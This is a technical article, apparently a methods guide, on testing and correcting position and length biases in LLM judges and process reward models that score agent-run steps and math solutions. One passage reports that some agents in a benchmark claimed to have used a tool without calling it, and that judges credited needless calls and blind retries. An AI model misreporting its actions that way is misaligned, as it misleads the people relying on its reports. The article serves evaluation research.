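|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | +2.6 | 0.0 | −2.2 | −6.7 | −12.0 |
| Strategy | +3.5 | +2.9 | −1.0 | −3.4 | −14.7 |
| Inference | −7.3 | −9.2 | −12.9 | −19.7 | −27.9 |
| Computation | −2.5 | −7.7 | −13.8 | −21.0 | −34.4 |
| Verification | +13.7 | −0.9 | −15.1 | −16.7 | −30.2 |
| Restatement | +9.7 | +1.0 | −3.3 | −10.4 | −43.9 |

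Bias falls from each fifth to the next for every step type, so the drift is not merely a result of solutions beginning with setup and ending with computation. The fall ranges from about 15 points for setup to 54 for restatements, so using one offset per position would correct some types too much and others too little.

The two categories with the steepest falls, restatement and verification, are also the least reliably sorted. When a second model, GLM-5.2, sorted 200 of the steps again, it agreed with GPT-5-mini on only 27% of the restatements and 12% of the verification steps, compared with 91% of the computation steps and 94% of the strategy steps. The results for computation and strategy are therefore more reliable, and they still show falls of 32 and 18 points.

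### How much of the drift is due to position

The table shows that the bias changes with position, but position may not be the cause. Late steps might differ from early ones in other ways that the human label doesn't capture.

The drift can't have come from how neutral steps were counted. PRM800K's annotators could rate a step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and Murugaboopathy and colleagues counted neutral steps as unsound. In the least favourable case, where every step counted as unsound in the first fifth was really neutral, counting neutral steps as sound would change the bias there from +2.7 to −7.6. In the last fifth, the same change could only make the bias more negative, so the two ends of the solution would still differ by at least 24.6 points.

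Late steps also tend to be longer, and GPT-5-mini was especially strict with steps of more than 200 characters. But only 3% of the steps are that long, and even if all of them were in the last fifth, the shorter steps there would still have an average bias of about −34.

Selection is harder to rule out. The first and last fifths of a complete solution can differ by at most one step, however the steps are numbered. In this dataset, the first fifth averages 1.35 more steps per solution than the last, so many solutions must be missing some of their final steps. Annotators who stopped at the first wrong step would leave a gap like this. ProcessBench, another set of labelled mathematics solutions, marks only the first error. If annotators stopped at that point here, a late step would appear in the data only when the solution had gone well until then, which would also explain why the human ratings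 don't fall. A judge that treats later steps as more likely to be wrong would then look too strict on these unusually good solutions, but might be closer to the truth on ordinary ones. This would only partly justify the judge's strictness, since its input included the earlier steps and it could have checked them.

The drift may also be specific to one grader. On the same 1,000 steps, GLM-5.2 had an overall bias of −1.4 points, compared with −7.8 for GPT-5-mini. Its correlation between position and error was −0.12, which is in the same direction as GPT-5-mini's but about half as strong. Two models are too few to establish a general rule.

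These solutions averaged 6.6 graded steps, most of them under 100 characters long, whereas a single step in the invented agent run is 4,000 tokens, mostly tool output. We can't tell from the table what the bias would be at step 50 of such a run, or even whether it would be negative.

### Moving the same step to different positions

A cleaner test would keep the step the same and change only its position. Most agent steps depend too much on earlier steps to be moved, but a few don't, such as a command that lists the contents of a folder the agent never changes. Its output is the same at any point in the run, and later steps don't have to refer to it.

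The tester could insert that step, with its output, after steps 6, 18, 30, 42 and 54 of the 60-step run, making five 61-step versions, and have the judge score the inserted step in each. The versions are otherwise identical, so subtracting the early score from the late one removes the effect of the run's difficulty. Averaging these differences over many runs gives the position effect.

It helps to insert a flawed step in the same way. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests judges by damaging a correct agent run in nine ways, such as adding a call to a made-up tool or removing a reasoning step, and checking whether the judge prefers the original. To test for drift, one would insert the same made-up tool call at each of the five positions and compare the scores for that step.

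Using both sound and flawed steps lets the tester distinguish two problems. If the sound step's score drops from 0.8 to 0.6 between early and late positions and the flawed step's drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the judge has become stricter but still separates them as well as before. If the sound step's score drops to 0.6 while the flawed step's stays at 0.4, the gap between them has halved, and adding a constant to the late scores won't restore it. For 40 runs, this design takes 40 × 5 × 2 = 400 scores and needs no human labels, because the tester already knows which steps are flawed.

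Inserting the same step at different positions keeps its correctness fixed but may change its contribution. Listing a folder may help at step 6 and be pointless at step 54, so a judge asked about contribution would be right to score it lower at step 54. The test works best when it asks the judge about correctness or inserts a step that is useless at any position. An inserted step may also look out of place at some positions, so it helps to use many runs and several different steps.

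A variation leaves the step where it is and removes earlier steps that are irrelevant to it. If the score of step 50 rises when the judge receives 20 earlier steps instead of 49, the amount of preceding text probably caused the increase.

### Possible causes

Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest three reasons for the late strictness: the grader's uncertainty accumulates as the solution gets longer, it confuses the soundness of a late step with the correctness of the final answer, and late steps are longer and more complex. They present these as the causes in the main text, but in the appendix they list them only as factors that may contribute. They did not run an experiment to separate the three.

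In a side experiment, they replaced the earlier steps in the prompt with graded examples from similar problems, and the share of steps that GPT-5-mini marked as sound fell from 82.5% to 56.5%. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 points, and putting the earlier steps back recovered 14.9 of them. This grader apparently becomes stricter when the prompt lacks the earlier steps that a step depends on. Late steps depend on more earlier steps, so a grader that uses earlier steps poorly might mark late ones down for the same reason, though nobody has tested this.

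Language models often recall information from the beginning and end of a long text better than from the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reproduced this pattern by training small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, while models that had to recall only the last few items did better on the most recent ones. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall became U-shaped, with the lowest accuracy in the middle. A larger model, Llama-3.2 1B, recalled the whole list almost perfectly after the same training.

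The preference for the beginning seems to depend partly on attention sinks, where the first tokens attract a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. Disrupting the sinks removed the preference and impaired recall of the whole list, but left recall of recent items intact. A U shape can also occur in models without attention. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found one in Falcon Mamba 7B, which instead carries a compressed memory from one token to the next. The dip was deeper when every fact in the list had the same form, such as "Mike likes Sara". Agent runs often contain similar repetition, with successive tool calls in the same format, but the experiment did not include agent runs.

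Both studies measured recall, which is only part of what a judge has to do. In the hindsight view, a judge that recalls the middle of its context poorly should be least accurate about steps in the middle of the run. In the prefix view, the step to score is always at the end of the text, so the judge is more likely to miss evidence from the middle of the history, such as a file the agent read 30 steps earlier. Neither prediction matches GPT-5-mini's steady decline over solutions of a few hundred words, so mid-context weakness probably did not cause the mathematics result. It is still a plausible problem for runs of 100,000 tokens.

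**Later steps that inherit an earlier mistake.** When an agent makes a mistake, error messages and failed retries tend to appear in later steps. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". In their example, the agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page and spends the following steps trying to recover. A method that scores each step on its own is liable to pick one of the failed recoveries as the decisive error. They use a language model's attention patterns to estimate which earlier steps a late step draws on, then pass some of the late step's error score back to them. They report that this helps locate the decisive step, which indirectly supports the explanation. However, the scores come from the model's internal representations, not from a judge's verdicts.

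*StepFinder* (2026) describes the same tendency in models that look only at individual steps. Its cruder remedy adds to each step's error score a term that declines linearly from the first step to the last, so early steps start with higher scores. This helps when the decisive errors are early, but it is itself a position effect and would make the scores worse on runs that fail late.

Pisupati and colleagues had their judge assess each step in a separate call, without its verdicts on earlier steps, so a harsh score at step 14 cannot directly influence the score at step 15. The history still gets longer with each step, so this method does not remove any drift caused by the amount of text.

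### What is known about agent runs

Measurements of signed bias by position on agent runs are hard to find. Heady Zhang's test on replayed ALFWorld runs fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. Most other published results instead concern whether a judge asked to name the decisive step picks one too early or too late.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 39 failed runs by an airline customer-service agent. The reference step was usually near the end of the run, on average 87% of the way through. In the 32 runs with at least six steps, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps 18 times and the reference step only six times. This looks like a strong bias towards early steps, the opposite of the late blame that GPT-5-mini's pattern would produce.

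Much of the disagreement was about definitions. Most of these agents failed by giving up while the task was still achievable, so no single action had ruined the run. For those runs, Naagarajan and Streif used the point where the agent gave up as the reference. The judge's prompt did not mention this convention, and GPT-4o looked for an early root cause instead. They then tested a different judge, Mistral-Small-24B, with and without an explanation of the convention:

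| Runs | Explained? | Average position of chosen step | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B agent | No | 0.14 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B agent | Yes | 0.54 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B agent | No | 0.28 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B agent | Yes | 0.73 | 31% |

Changing the wording moved the average chosen step by at least 40% of the run's length, which is enough to be mistaken for a large position effect.

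Position can also make a judge look better than it is. On the same two sets of runs, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 88% and 67% of the time, beating the judge even after the explanation. In a larger collection of airline and retail runs, replay could confirm a decisive step for only 66 of 596 failures, and on those, rules based on position alone did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting a method's accuracy minus that of the best position-only rule. On one of the two subsets of failure logs in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, compared with 25.4% for the best method in the original work.

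The other evidence comes from FAULT, a training method that Zhu, Liu and colleagues introduced in *My FAULT* (2026). The agent's own model reads each finished run, lists the errors and quotes the step where each occurred. A program then checks the quotes and spreads a penalty over the cited steps. To test whether the penalties fell on the right steps, the researchers had a separate judge, Qwen3.8-Max, mark the decisive error in 300 failed ALFWorld runs, all 30 steps long, without seeing the penalties. They did the same for 300 runs from GiGPO, a method that uses no language-model judge and instead compares the results of runs that pass through the same state.

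| | FAULT | GiGPO | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most penalised step is exactly the judge's step | 82 of 300 | 21 of 300 | – |
| Most penalised step is within one step of it | 34.1% | 11.9% | 9.9% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.494 | 0.303 | 0.266 |

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the judge's step when steps are sorted from largest to smallest penalty, again allowing an error of one step. It would be 1 if the most penalised step were always the judge's choice or a step next to it. GiGPO's largest penalty came a median of five steps after the judge's choice.

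These figures measure agreement with a judge, since nobody replayed the runs or labelled them by hand. When Zhu and colleagues had 48 runs relabelled, the new label was within one step of the old one 75% of the time. The reference judge had to choose the earliest decisive step. FAULT is instructed to count a chain of errors only once, and its penalties give extra weight to the first error. Both sets of rules favour early steps, which could raise agreement without making either model more accurate. The results are good evidence that FAULT concentrates its penalties near the step another model would choose, but they don't establish whether either model's choices drift.

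*AgentProcessBench* could supply the missing measurement. If its runs are split into fifths by position, each fifth has about 1,700 human-labelled steps, which should be enough to detect a drift as large as the one in mathematics. Its runs are short, so it would reveal less about drift at step 50 than at step 8. The judge would also have to carry errors forward, as the labels do.

### Correcting the drift with written feedback

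LUCID is mainly a method for correcting a biased grader, and it does so without retraining. The procedure has five stages:

1. Experts label a diagnostic sample, typically 1,000 steps. The program computes the grader's overall signed bias, its bias for each step type and the correlation between position and error.
2. A first check stops the process unless the overall bias is more than two clustered standard errors from zero and larger than 2 points.
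3. The program writes the results into a fixed text template and adds it to the grading prompt. One message began "You predict 83.1% of steps correct, but the true rate is 91.3%". It went on to give the bias for computation and verification steps, reported that the grader under-rated later steps, and asked it to be less conservative.
4. The grader grades new steps with this prompt.
5. A second check compares the old and new grades on 100 to 500 freshly labelled steps. If the overall bias has not shrunk, the program goes back to the old grades.

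On 1,000 new steps, one pass reduced the size of the bias from 7.8 points to 0.9 and raised accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7%. The grader marked 76 sound steps as unsound, down from 144, and caught 17 of the 84 unsound steps, down from 18. Murugaboopathy and colleagues tested a purely arithmetical correction by randomly flipping grades to match the known bias for each type and position. Accuracy was about the same, but the grader caught only about 7% of unsound steps instead of 20%.

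The feedback changed how strict the grader was but did little to help it tell good steps from bad. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, its accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.3%, only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The detail in the message also mattered little. Across four runs per version, giving only the overall bias raised accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 5.1 for the full message in the same test and 2.3 for the position trend alone. A grader can't work out from a correlation such as "r = −0.22" how much to adjust its score at a given step.

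The danger of this kind of feedback is clearest on Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing actions that is the closest thing to agent data in LUCID. On a version where almost every action was sound, GPT-5-mini initially rejected nearly all of them, and feedback raised its accuracy from 10.8% to 97.4%. On a version with a balanced mix of sound and unsound actions, its overall bias was already only 0.4 points, and feedback increased it to 38.6 points while raising accuracy from 50.8% to 61.0%. The first check would have prevented this increase in bias by skipping the correction.

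Murugaboopathy and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis from early steps works on late ones. They computed the bias from 636 labelled steps in the first half of solutions and applied the feedback to 1,000 steps from the second half:

| Feedback | Accuracy on late steps | Signed bias on late steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | −18.4 |
| From early steps only | 78.8% | −8.8 |
| From all positions | 79.1% | −8.5 |

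The early diagnosis transferred almost perfectly, losing 0.3 points of accuracy. But even the full diagnosis left late steps under-rated by about 8.5 points. The overall bias after correction is near zero partly because opposite errors cancel. Late steps make up about 38% of the total, so for the overall bias to be only 1 or 2 points below zero, early steps must now be over-rated by roughly 2 to 4 points. The second check would not catch this, because it uses only the overall figure.

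Anyone who uses the loop on a judge should therefore run that check separately in each fifth of the run. Murugaboopathy and colleagues propose writing feedback for each part of the run, which might remove more of the drift, but they have not tested this. It would also need a different sample, because 1,000 steps drawn at random from their data would include only about 80 from the last fifth, and only six or so of those would be unsound.

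## Checking whether wordy steps and padded runs score too well

The effects of words per step and steps per run need separate tests, because a judge that doesn't give wordy steps higher scores may still give higher scores to long lists of tool calls. Each test compares two versions of the same material that differ only in length.

### Why a raw correlation misleads

The easiest check is to correlate the judge's scores with length across many runs, but the result can have the wrong sign. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as service agents handling complaints from a simulated customer. GPT-5 judged each finished conversation on three scales from 1 to 5: how the agent treated the customer, how well it ran the process, and how suitable the remedy was.

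GPT-5 was also one of the seven agents. It wrote the most words and had almost the highest scores. Each agent's rough word total (average turns times average words per turn) has a correlation of about +0.42 with its average score. That looks like a mild preference for length, but seven agents are too few to establish one.

Ng and colleagues used a regression that removes the differences between agents and between complaints:

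$$J_{im} = \alpha + \beta \log W_{im} + \gamma_m + \delta_i + \varepsilon_{im}$$

Here $J_{im}$ is the score of agent $m$ on complaint $i$, and $W_{im}$ is the number of words the agent wrote. $\gamma_m$ accounts for each agent's average level, and $\delta_i$ for the difficulty of each complaint. The estimate of $\beta$ for the overall score was −0.285. If the logarithm is natural, twice as many words went with a score about 0.2 points lower. The coefficient was −0.554 for the treatment of the customer, −0.236 for the process and −0.066 for the remedy. The relation between length and score, which is positive across agents, is therefore negative once agent and complaint are held fixed.

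Neither figure isolates the effect of length on the judge's scores. Conversations that go badly often last longer, so low scores can go with high word counts even if the judge ignores length. The regression adjusts for average differences between agents and between complaints, but not for how a particular conversation went. Ng and colleagues conclude that longer responses get no scoring advantage. That fairly describes these conversations, but GPT-5 might still score a padded conversation above an equally good short one.

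Individual steps have the same problem. A very short step may leave out necessary reasoning, and a long one may come from a hard part of the task. Late steps also tend to be longer, so a position effect can look like a length effect.

### Scoring the same step at two lengths

The paired test for steps removes these differences. The tester rewrites a step at greater length with the same content, puts each version after the same history, and has the judge score both. Over $n$ steps, the average effect of doubling the length is

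$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s(x_i^{+}) - s(x_i)}{\log_2\left(\ell(x_i^{+})/\ell(x_i)\right)}$$

where $x_i$ is the original step, $x_i^{+}$ is the longer version, $s$ is the judge's score and $\ell$ is the length. If expanding a step from 150 words to 600 raises its score from 0.6 to 0.7, the effect is 0.05 per doubling.

Pairing also saves labels and money. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.19, so 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.019. Comparing 100 long steps with 100 unrelated short ones would give a standard error of 0.042 and leave in all the confounding. If several steps come from one task, the tester should cluster the standard errors by task, as in the position test.

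For an agent, the tester has to decide which part of the step to lengthen. Most of the 4,000 tokens in each step of the invented run would be tool output. If the agent wrote 300 of them, padding its reasoning to bring that total to 900 triples the agent's text but lengthens the whole step by only 15%. The result is clearest if the tester leaves the tool call and its output unchanged and reports the effect relative to how much the agent's own text grew. Padding the tool's output, for example with irrelevant search results, is a different test.

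The sample should include flawed steps. In the invented run, a longer explanation of the misread file at step 14 might raise that step's score, while a longer account of the sensible search at step 8 might make no difference. The average effect would then be small, even though wordiness was making the most important errors harder to detect.

Rewriting a step can change more than its length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that reward models favour or penalise text according to how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models. A rewritten step might therefore score differently just because another model wrote it, so it's worth adding a control that the same model has rewritten at the original length. The formatting should also stay the same. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), four of five judges strongly preferred answers in markdown,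 a simple way of marking headings and lists, to plain prose with the same content.

### Evidence from process reward models

The closest published version of this test is in mathematics. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took worked solutions from three models and lengthened every step in two ways. One version repeated each step's text. For the other, they prompted a DeepSeek model to expand each step slightly without changing the number of steps or correcting any mistakes. A process reward model then scored each step of the original and longer versions between 0 and 1.

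The longer steps consistently scored higher. Zheng and colleagues plot this as a shift between two distributions and do not report points per doubling of length, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with that for other judges. The repeated version adds no new wording, so the rewriting model's style cannot have caused any increase there.

In a hand check of 300 of the expanded sentences, 95.3% had kept their meaning. The other 4.7% limit how small an effect the test can detect. If they changed the score by 0.5 on average, all in the same direction, they would move the overall average by about 0.02.

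### How CoLD corrects the scores

CoLD combines a fixed length penalty with a second model that estimates the part of the score due to wordiness. The corrected score of a step $x$ is

$$r^{*}(x) = r_\theta(x)\,\sigma(b_\phi(\tilde{x})) - c\,\sigma(b_\phi(\tilde{x})) - \alpha\,\ell(x)$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the process reward model's score, $b_\phi$ is the output of the second model (the *bias estimator*), and $\sigma$ maps that output to the range from 0 to 1. The constant $c$ sets the strength of the correction. The last term is the length penalty, where $\ell(x)$ is the step's length in tokens.

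The length penalty worked best overall with $\alpha$ at 0.0001, so a 300-token step loses 0.03. This setting would need adjusting for agents, because a 4,000-token step from the invented run would lose 0.4, mostly for tool output that the agent didn't write. Too strong a penalty does harm even in mathematics, where accuracy on one test set fell from 49.2% to 38.8% with $\alpha$ at 0.1.

**The bias estimator** is a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters. It should respond to length and wordy style but not to whether the step is right, so Zheng and colleagues scramble its input. They shift each token's number in the vocabulary by a random amount of up to five places, which garbles the text but keeps its length. Without the scrambling, accuracy fell by about two points on both test sets, probably because the estimator picked up some of the meaning, which the correction then removed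 from the score.

The effect of the estimator is easier to see after grouping the first two terms:

$$r^{*}(x) = \left(r_\theta(x) - c\right)\sigma(b_\phi(\tilde{x})) - \alpha\,\ell(x)$$

Zheng and colleagues recommend a value of about 1.1 for $c$. Since $r_\theta$ is below 1, the bracket is then always negative, and a higher bias estimate always lowers the score. Wordiness lowers the scores of weak steps more than those of strong ones. If $\sigma(b_\phi)$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a step with $r_\theta = 0.9$ loses 0.04 and a step with $r_\theta = 0.3$ loses 0.16. With $c = 0.7$, which worked best for solutions from one of the three models, any step rated above 0.7 gains from a higher bias estimate. The corrected score is also no longer on a scale from 0 to 1. That doesn't matter for ranking solutions, but anyone using it as step credit would have to rescale it.

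**Joint training.** The developer can train the estimator alone and leave the process reward model as it is, or train both together. Joint training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_r\,\rho_r^2 - \lambda_b\,\rho_b^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting whether each step is correct. The correlation between the reward model's score and step length is $\rho_r$, and training pushes it towards zero. The corresponding correlation for the estimator is $\rho_b$, and training makes it as strong as possible. In the experiments, $\lambda_r$ was 0.1 and $\lambda_b$ was 0.5.

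The middle term penalises the raw correlation between scores and length, even when that correlation is justified. If long steps are wrong more often in the training data, an accurate model's scores should correlate with length, and the penalty pushes them away from the correct values. The correctness loss works against this, but it would be better to minimise the paired difference, which should be zero for an unbiased model whatever the data look like.

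Zheng and colleagues tested CoLD by having it choose one of 16 solutions to each problem. It chose the solution whose lowest step score was highest. These are the results for solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct on two sets of problems, MATH500 and GSM-Plus:

| Version | MATH500 accuracy | Average length | GSM-Plus accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
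| Length penalty only | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Bias estimator only | 44.8% | 525 | 71.5% | 304 |
| Penalty and estimator | 48.0% | 370 | 72.1% | 259 |
| Joint training, no penalty | 48.2% | 495 | 73.2% | 237 |
| Joint training and penalty | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

The penalty alone made the chosen solutions somewhat shorter but hardly changed accuracy. A second table gives the penalty alone 43.2% on MATH500, but the average printed beside that figure is consistent with 44.8%. The full method gained 4.4 points on MATH500, or 22 of 500 problems, but only 0.2 and 1.0 points on solutions from the two weaker models. Adding the penalty and estimator to other process reward models usually helped, but accuracy fell by about a point on both sets when EurusPRM chose among solutions from one of these weaker models.

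The accuracy gains are better evidence that the correction helps than the drop in length is. Of the 16 candidates, eight are original solutions and eight are lengthened versions, so a judge can reduce the average length by switching from a padded copy to its original, without getting any more problems right. Accuracy improves only when the judge picks a solution with a different answer.

### A grader that is stricter with long steps

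Murugaboopathy and colleagues found the opposite pattern in GPT-5-mini. When it graded human-labelled mathematics steps, its signed bias was about −30 points on steps longer than 200 characters, compared with −8.2 points across all steps.

Both results come from mathematics, but the judges and methods differ. Zheng and colleagues' main judge was a process reward model trained on human labels, while GPT-5-mini is a general model following a grading prompt. Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared the grader with human ratings, so a difference in the share of sound steps can't by itself explain the gap. But they compared different steps, not two versions of one step.

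Position remains a possible explanation. If most of the long steps were in the last fifth of the solutions, where the bias was −32.2 points, position alone could produce a figure close to −30, and length might have no effect. Long steps may also contain harder calculations. Repeating Zheng and colleagues' rewriting on the same steps would show whether GPT-5-mini penalises wordiness itself. Until someone does that, the −30 points can identify steps that this grader handles badly but can't establish the cause.

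### Adding steps to a run

To test for the second length effect, the tester pads a run with redundant steps and has the judge score it again. In the invented run, the tester might add 20 more reads of the same unchanged file, which turns 60 steps into 80. The task, the useful work and the outcome stay the same.

This result needs a different interpretation from the wordiness test because redundant steps waste time and money, so a judge may be right to score the padded run a little lower. A higher score would not be justified. The inserted steps should get about zero for contribution, and the scores of the original steps should not change. Spreading the insertions through the run keeps the test from also measuring how the judge treats late steps.

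If the run's score is calculated from step scores, length can affect it even when the judge has no length bias. Suppose the original 60 steps average 0.5 and the judge gives each of the 20 repeated reads 0.7 because each is technically correct. The total rises from 30 to 44, and the average rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Taking the lowest step score, as Zheng and colleagues did, can instead lower the score of a padded run. If the judge wrongly fails 2% of sound steps at random, a run of 60 sound steps has a 70% chance of containing at least one failure, and a run of 80 has an 80% chance. The tester should look at the step scores as well as the run's total.

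*BabelJudge* defines a version of this test for agents but reports no results for it. The test appends repeated steps to a correct run, shows the judge the original and padded runs in both orders, and records how often the judge prefers the padded one.

Its only padding results are for single responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared answers with copies that had repeated sentences added at the end, and preferred the padded copy 7.5% of the time in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each language had ten original answers and 40 judgements, so the judge preferred the padded copy three times in English and ten times in Hindi, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge usually detected the repetition in all four languages, but these results are weak evidence of whether it would detect repeated tool calls in a run of 60 steps.

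*BabelJudge* also combines its measures into a reliability score, which deducts points for verbosity only when the judge prefers the padded version more than half the time. A judge that chose the padded answer 49% of the time would lose no points, even though the padded answer is always worse. Anyone using the tool to check for verbosity bias should read the preference rate itself.

### Needless tool calls and futile retries

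There is some direct evidence about agents, though it is mostly qualitative. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of tool-using runs in which the judge has to pick the better run of each pair. The runs average 10.6 turns and range from 2 to 64. A panel of language models chose the preferred runs, and people checked a sample. Two human annotators agreed well, with Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the type of task.

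Wang and colleagues read through the judges' mistakes and found recurring patterns. When none of the available tools was relevant, judges often penalised agents that answered directly and preferred those that made unnecessary calls, a pattern Wang and colleagues call "effort bias". When a tool had failed, judges tended to credit any retry, even an exact repeat of the failed call. Similarly, when the user changed the request partway through, weak judges credited the agent for completing the original plan, although its tool calls no longer served the user's purpose.

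They don't report how often each pattern occurred, so the overall accuracy figures give only a rough idea. On the 275 pairs with irrelevant or unavailable tools, the best judge was right 75.6% of the time and GPT-5 69.7%. On the 361 pairs about recovering from errors, the best judge was right 75.4% of the time and GPT-5 69.4%. Blind retries were the most common fault in the rejected error-recovery runs, so they could account for many of the judges' mistakes there. In the group with irrelevant or unavailable tools, the most common fault was claiming to have used a tool without calling it, so most of the mistakes there may have nothing to do with effort bias.

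A preference for longer text can't easily explain these patterns, because Wang and colleagues matched the pairs roughly for length. With irrelevant tools, the better runs averaged 1,363 tokens and the worse ones 1,358. In the recovery tasks, the averages were 4,545 and 4,462 respectively. If the descriptions are right, the judges were responding to visible tool calls. A test that only makes the agent's reasoning wordier would not detect this.

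The padding test should therefore include different kinds of extra step. A repeated file read is harmless, a call to an irrelevant tool looks like effort, and an identical retry after an error looks like persistence. A judge with an effort bias would also tend to credit the invented agent's diligent work on the wrong file after step 14.

### The direction varies between judges

It would be convenient if all judges leaned the same way. Soumik's comparison suggests that they don't, at least for single responses. The test used 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one:

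| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Net number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to ±0.28, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference. The difference between Claude and Llama is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. One passage in the paper describes all five models as preferring shorter answers, but this contradicts the scores, which Soumik calculated by checking which answer was actually longer.

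A tie may not always be the right verdict, because an expanded answer may explain something more clearly. Soumik added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off, making the longer one better. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude can therefore pick the longer answer when its extra text is useful, so a blanket preference for brevity doesn't explain their results on the expanded pairs.

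Reward models, which return a score for a whole response, also differ. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on school mathematics. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words), and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). They measured how often each model scored each version of the correct answer above the incorrect one. If length doesn't affect a model's scores, its two rates should be equal.

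All five models had a statistically significant gap between short and verbose answers. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the short answers but much better with the verbose ones, so it was mostly rewarding length. Several newer models showed the opposite pattern and more often scored the incorrect answer higher when the correct one was verbose. Fein and colleagues note that the developers of these models had curated their training data to remove a preference for length, and may have overcorrected. The result also depends on the verbose versions staying correct, since any mistake introduced by the rewriting would rightly lower their scores.

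Their remedy works in either direction. They record the model's internal activations for verbose and short versions of correct answers, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1. They then remove that direction from the activation $\mathbf{h}$ before the model calculates its score:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

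This narrowed the gaps without reducing accuracy on the short answers. Unlike a length penalty, it doesn't require the developer to know whether the model scores longer answers too high or too low. It does require access to the model's activations, so it can't be used with judges available only through a company's interface.

### What to assume about an untested judge

An untested judge may favor longer or shorter text, and a builder should not guess which. Comparisons of single responses found preferences for both. None of the paired measurements covers the individual steps of an agent's run. The best evidence about steps comes from process reward models in mathematics, which scored longer versions higher.

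A length penalty is therefore a poor default. It would help with a judge like the older DeBERTa model, but it would worsen the bias of one that already marks down verbose but correct work. *BabelJudge* recommends the easier option of changing the judge's prompt to account for length, but it doesn't test whether this works. The new prompt might also lead a judge with no length preference to penalise necessary detail.

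A model family's reputation can't replace a test either. Newer versions may be trained on different data, and newer models have replaced all five judges in Soumik's comparison. A result for one version is at best a reason to test the next version for the same effect.

There is slightly more reason to suspect that judges score extra steps too high than that they do so for extra words. Wang and colleagues describe judges rewarding needless calls and futile retries, and nobody has reported agent judges that routinely punish harmless extra steps too much. If there is time for only one test of an agent judge, the best choice is probably to insert useless tool calls and repeated failures.

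A length effect matters less when the judge clearly separates good steps from bad ones. Suppose the judge adds 0.05 to a step's score each time its length doubles, and one agent writes four times as much as another for the same work. The wordier agent's steps gain 0.1. If the judge scores sound steps 0.6 higher than flawed ones, this will rarely change which step gets the blame. If the gap is only 0.1, a wordy mistake scores as well as a terse correct step. The builder should measure the length effect and the gap on the same runs before deciding on a correction. The gap should be measured again afterwards, because a correction that removes the length effect can also make the judge worse at telling good steps from bad.

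## Judging a run that is longer than the judge's context window

The tests for position and length effects assume that the judge reads the steps it scores. In the invented run of 60 steps, the judge can't read them all, because the run has 240,000 tokens and the judge's context window holds 128,000. If the developer reserves 8,000 tokens for the rubric and the answer, the number of whole steps that fit is

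$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{128{,}000 - 8{,}000}{4{,}000} \right\rfloor = 30$$

The developer has to drop the other half of the run or shorten all of it. The prefix view only delays the problem, because the history up to step $t$ has $4{,}000t$ tokens, which fits through step 30 but needs cutting from step 31 onwards.

Comparing two such runs in one prompt takes 480,000 tokens. If the 120,000 available tokens are split evenly, each run gets 60,000, enough for 15 of its 60 steps. A program that joins the two records and keeps the first 120,000 tokens would send 30 steps of the first run and none of the second. Wang and colleagues think the doubled text probably explains why judges that compare two runs at once lost accuracy most steeply on long runs. Scoring each run in its own call avoids the doubling.

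The simplest remedy is a judge with a larger window. The invented run and the reserved space total 248,000 tokens, which just fits in a window of 256,000. *SWE-RM* (2025), which describes a reward model for coding agents, reports a substantial gain from raising the window from 32,000 tokens to 256,000. Part of the gain comes from scoring more runs. With a small window, many long runs receive no valid score, so a developer using the model to pick the best of several attempts misses correct solutions that are long. This looks like a strong bias against long runs, although the model never read them. The larger window needs only about twice the GPU memory.

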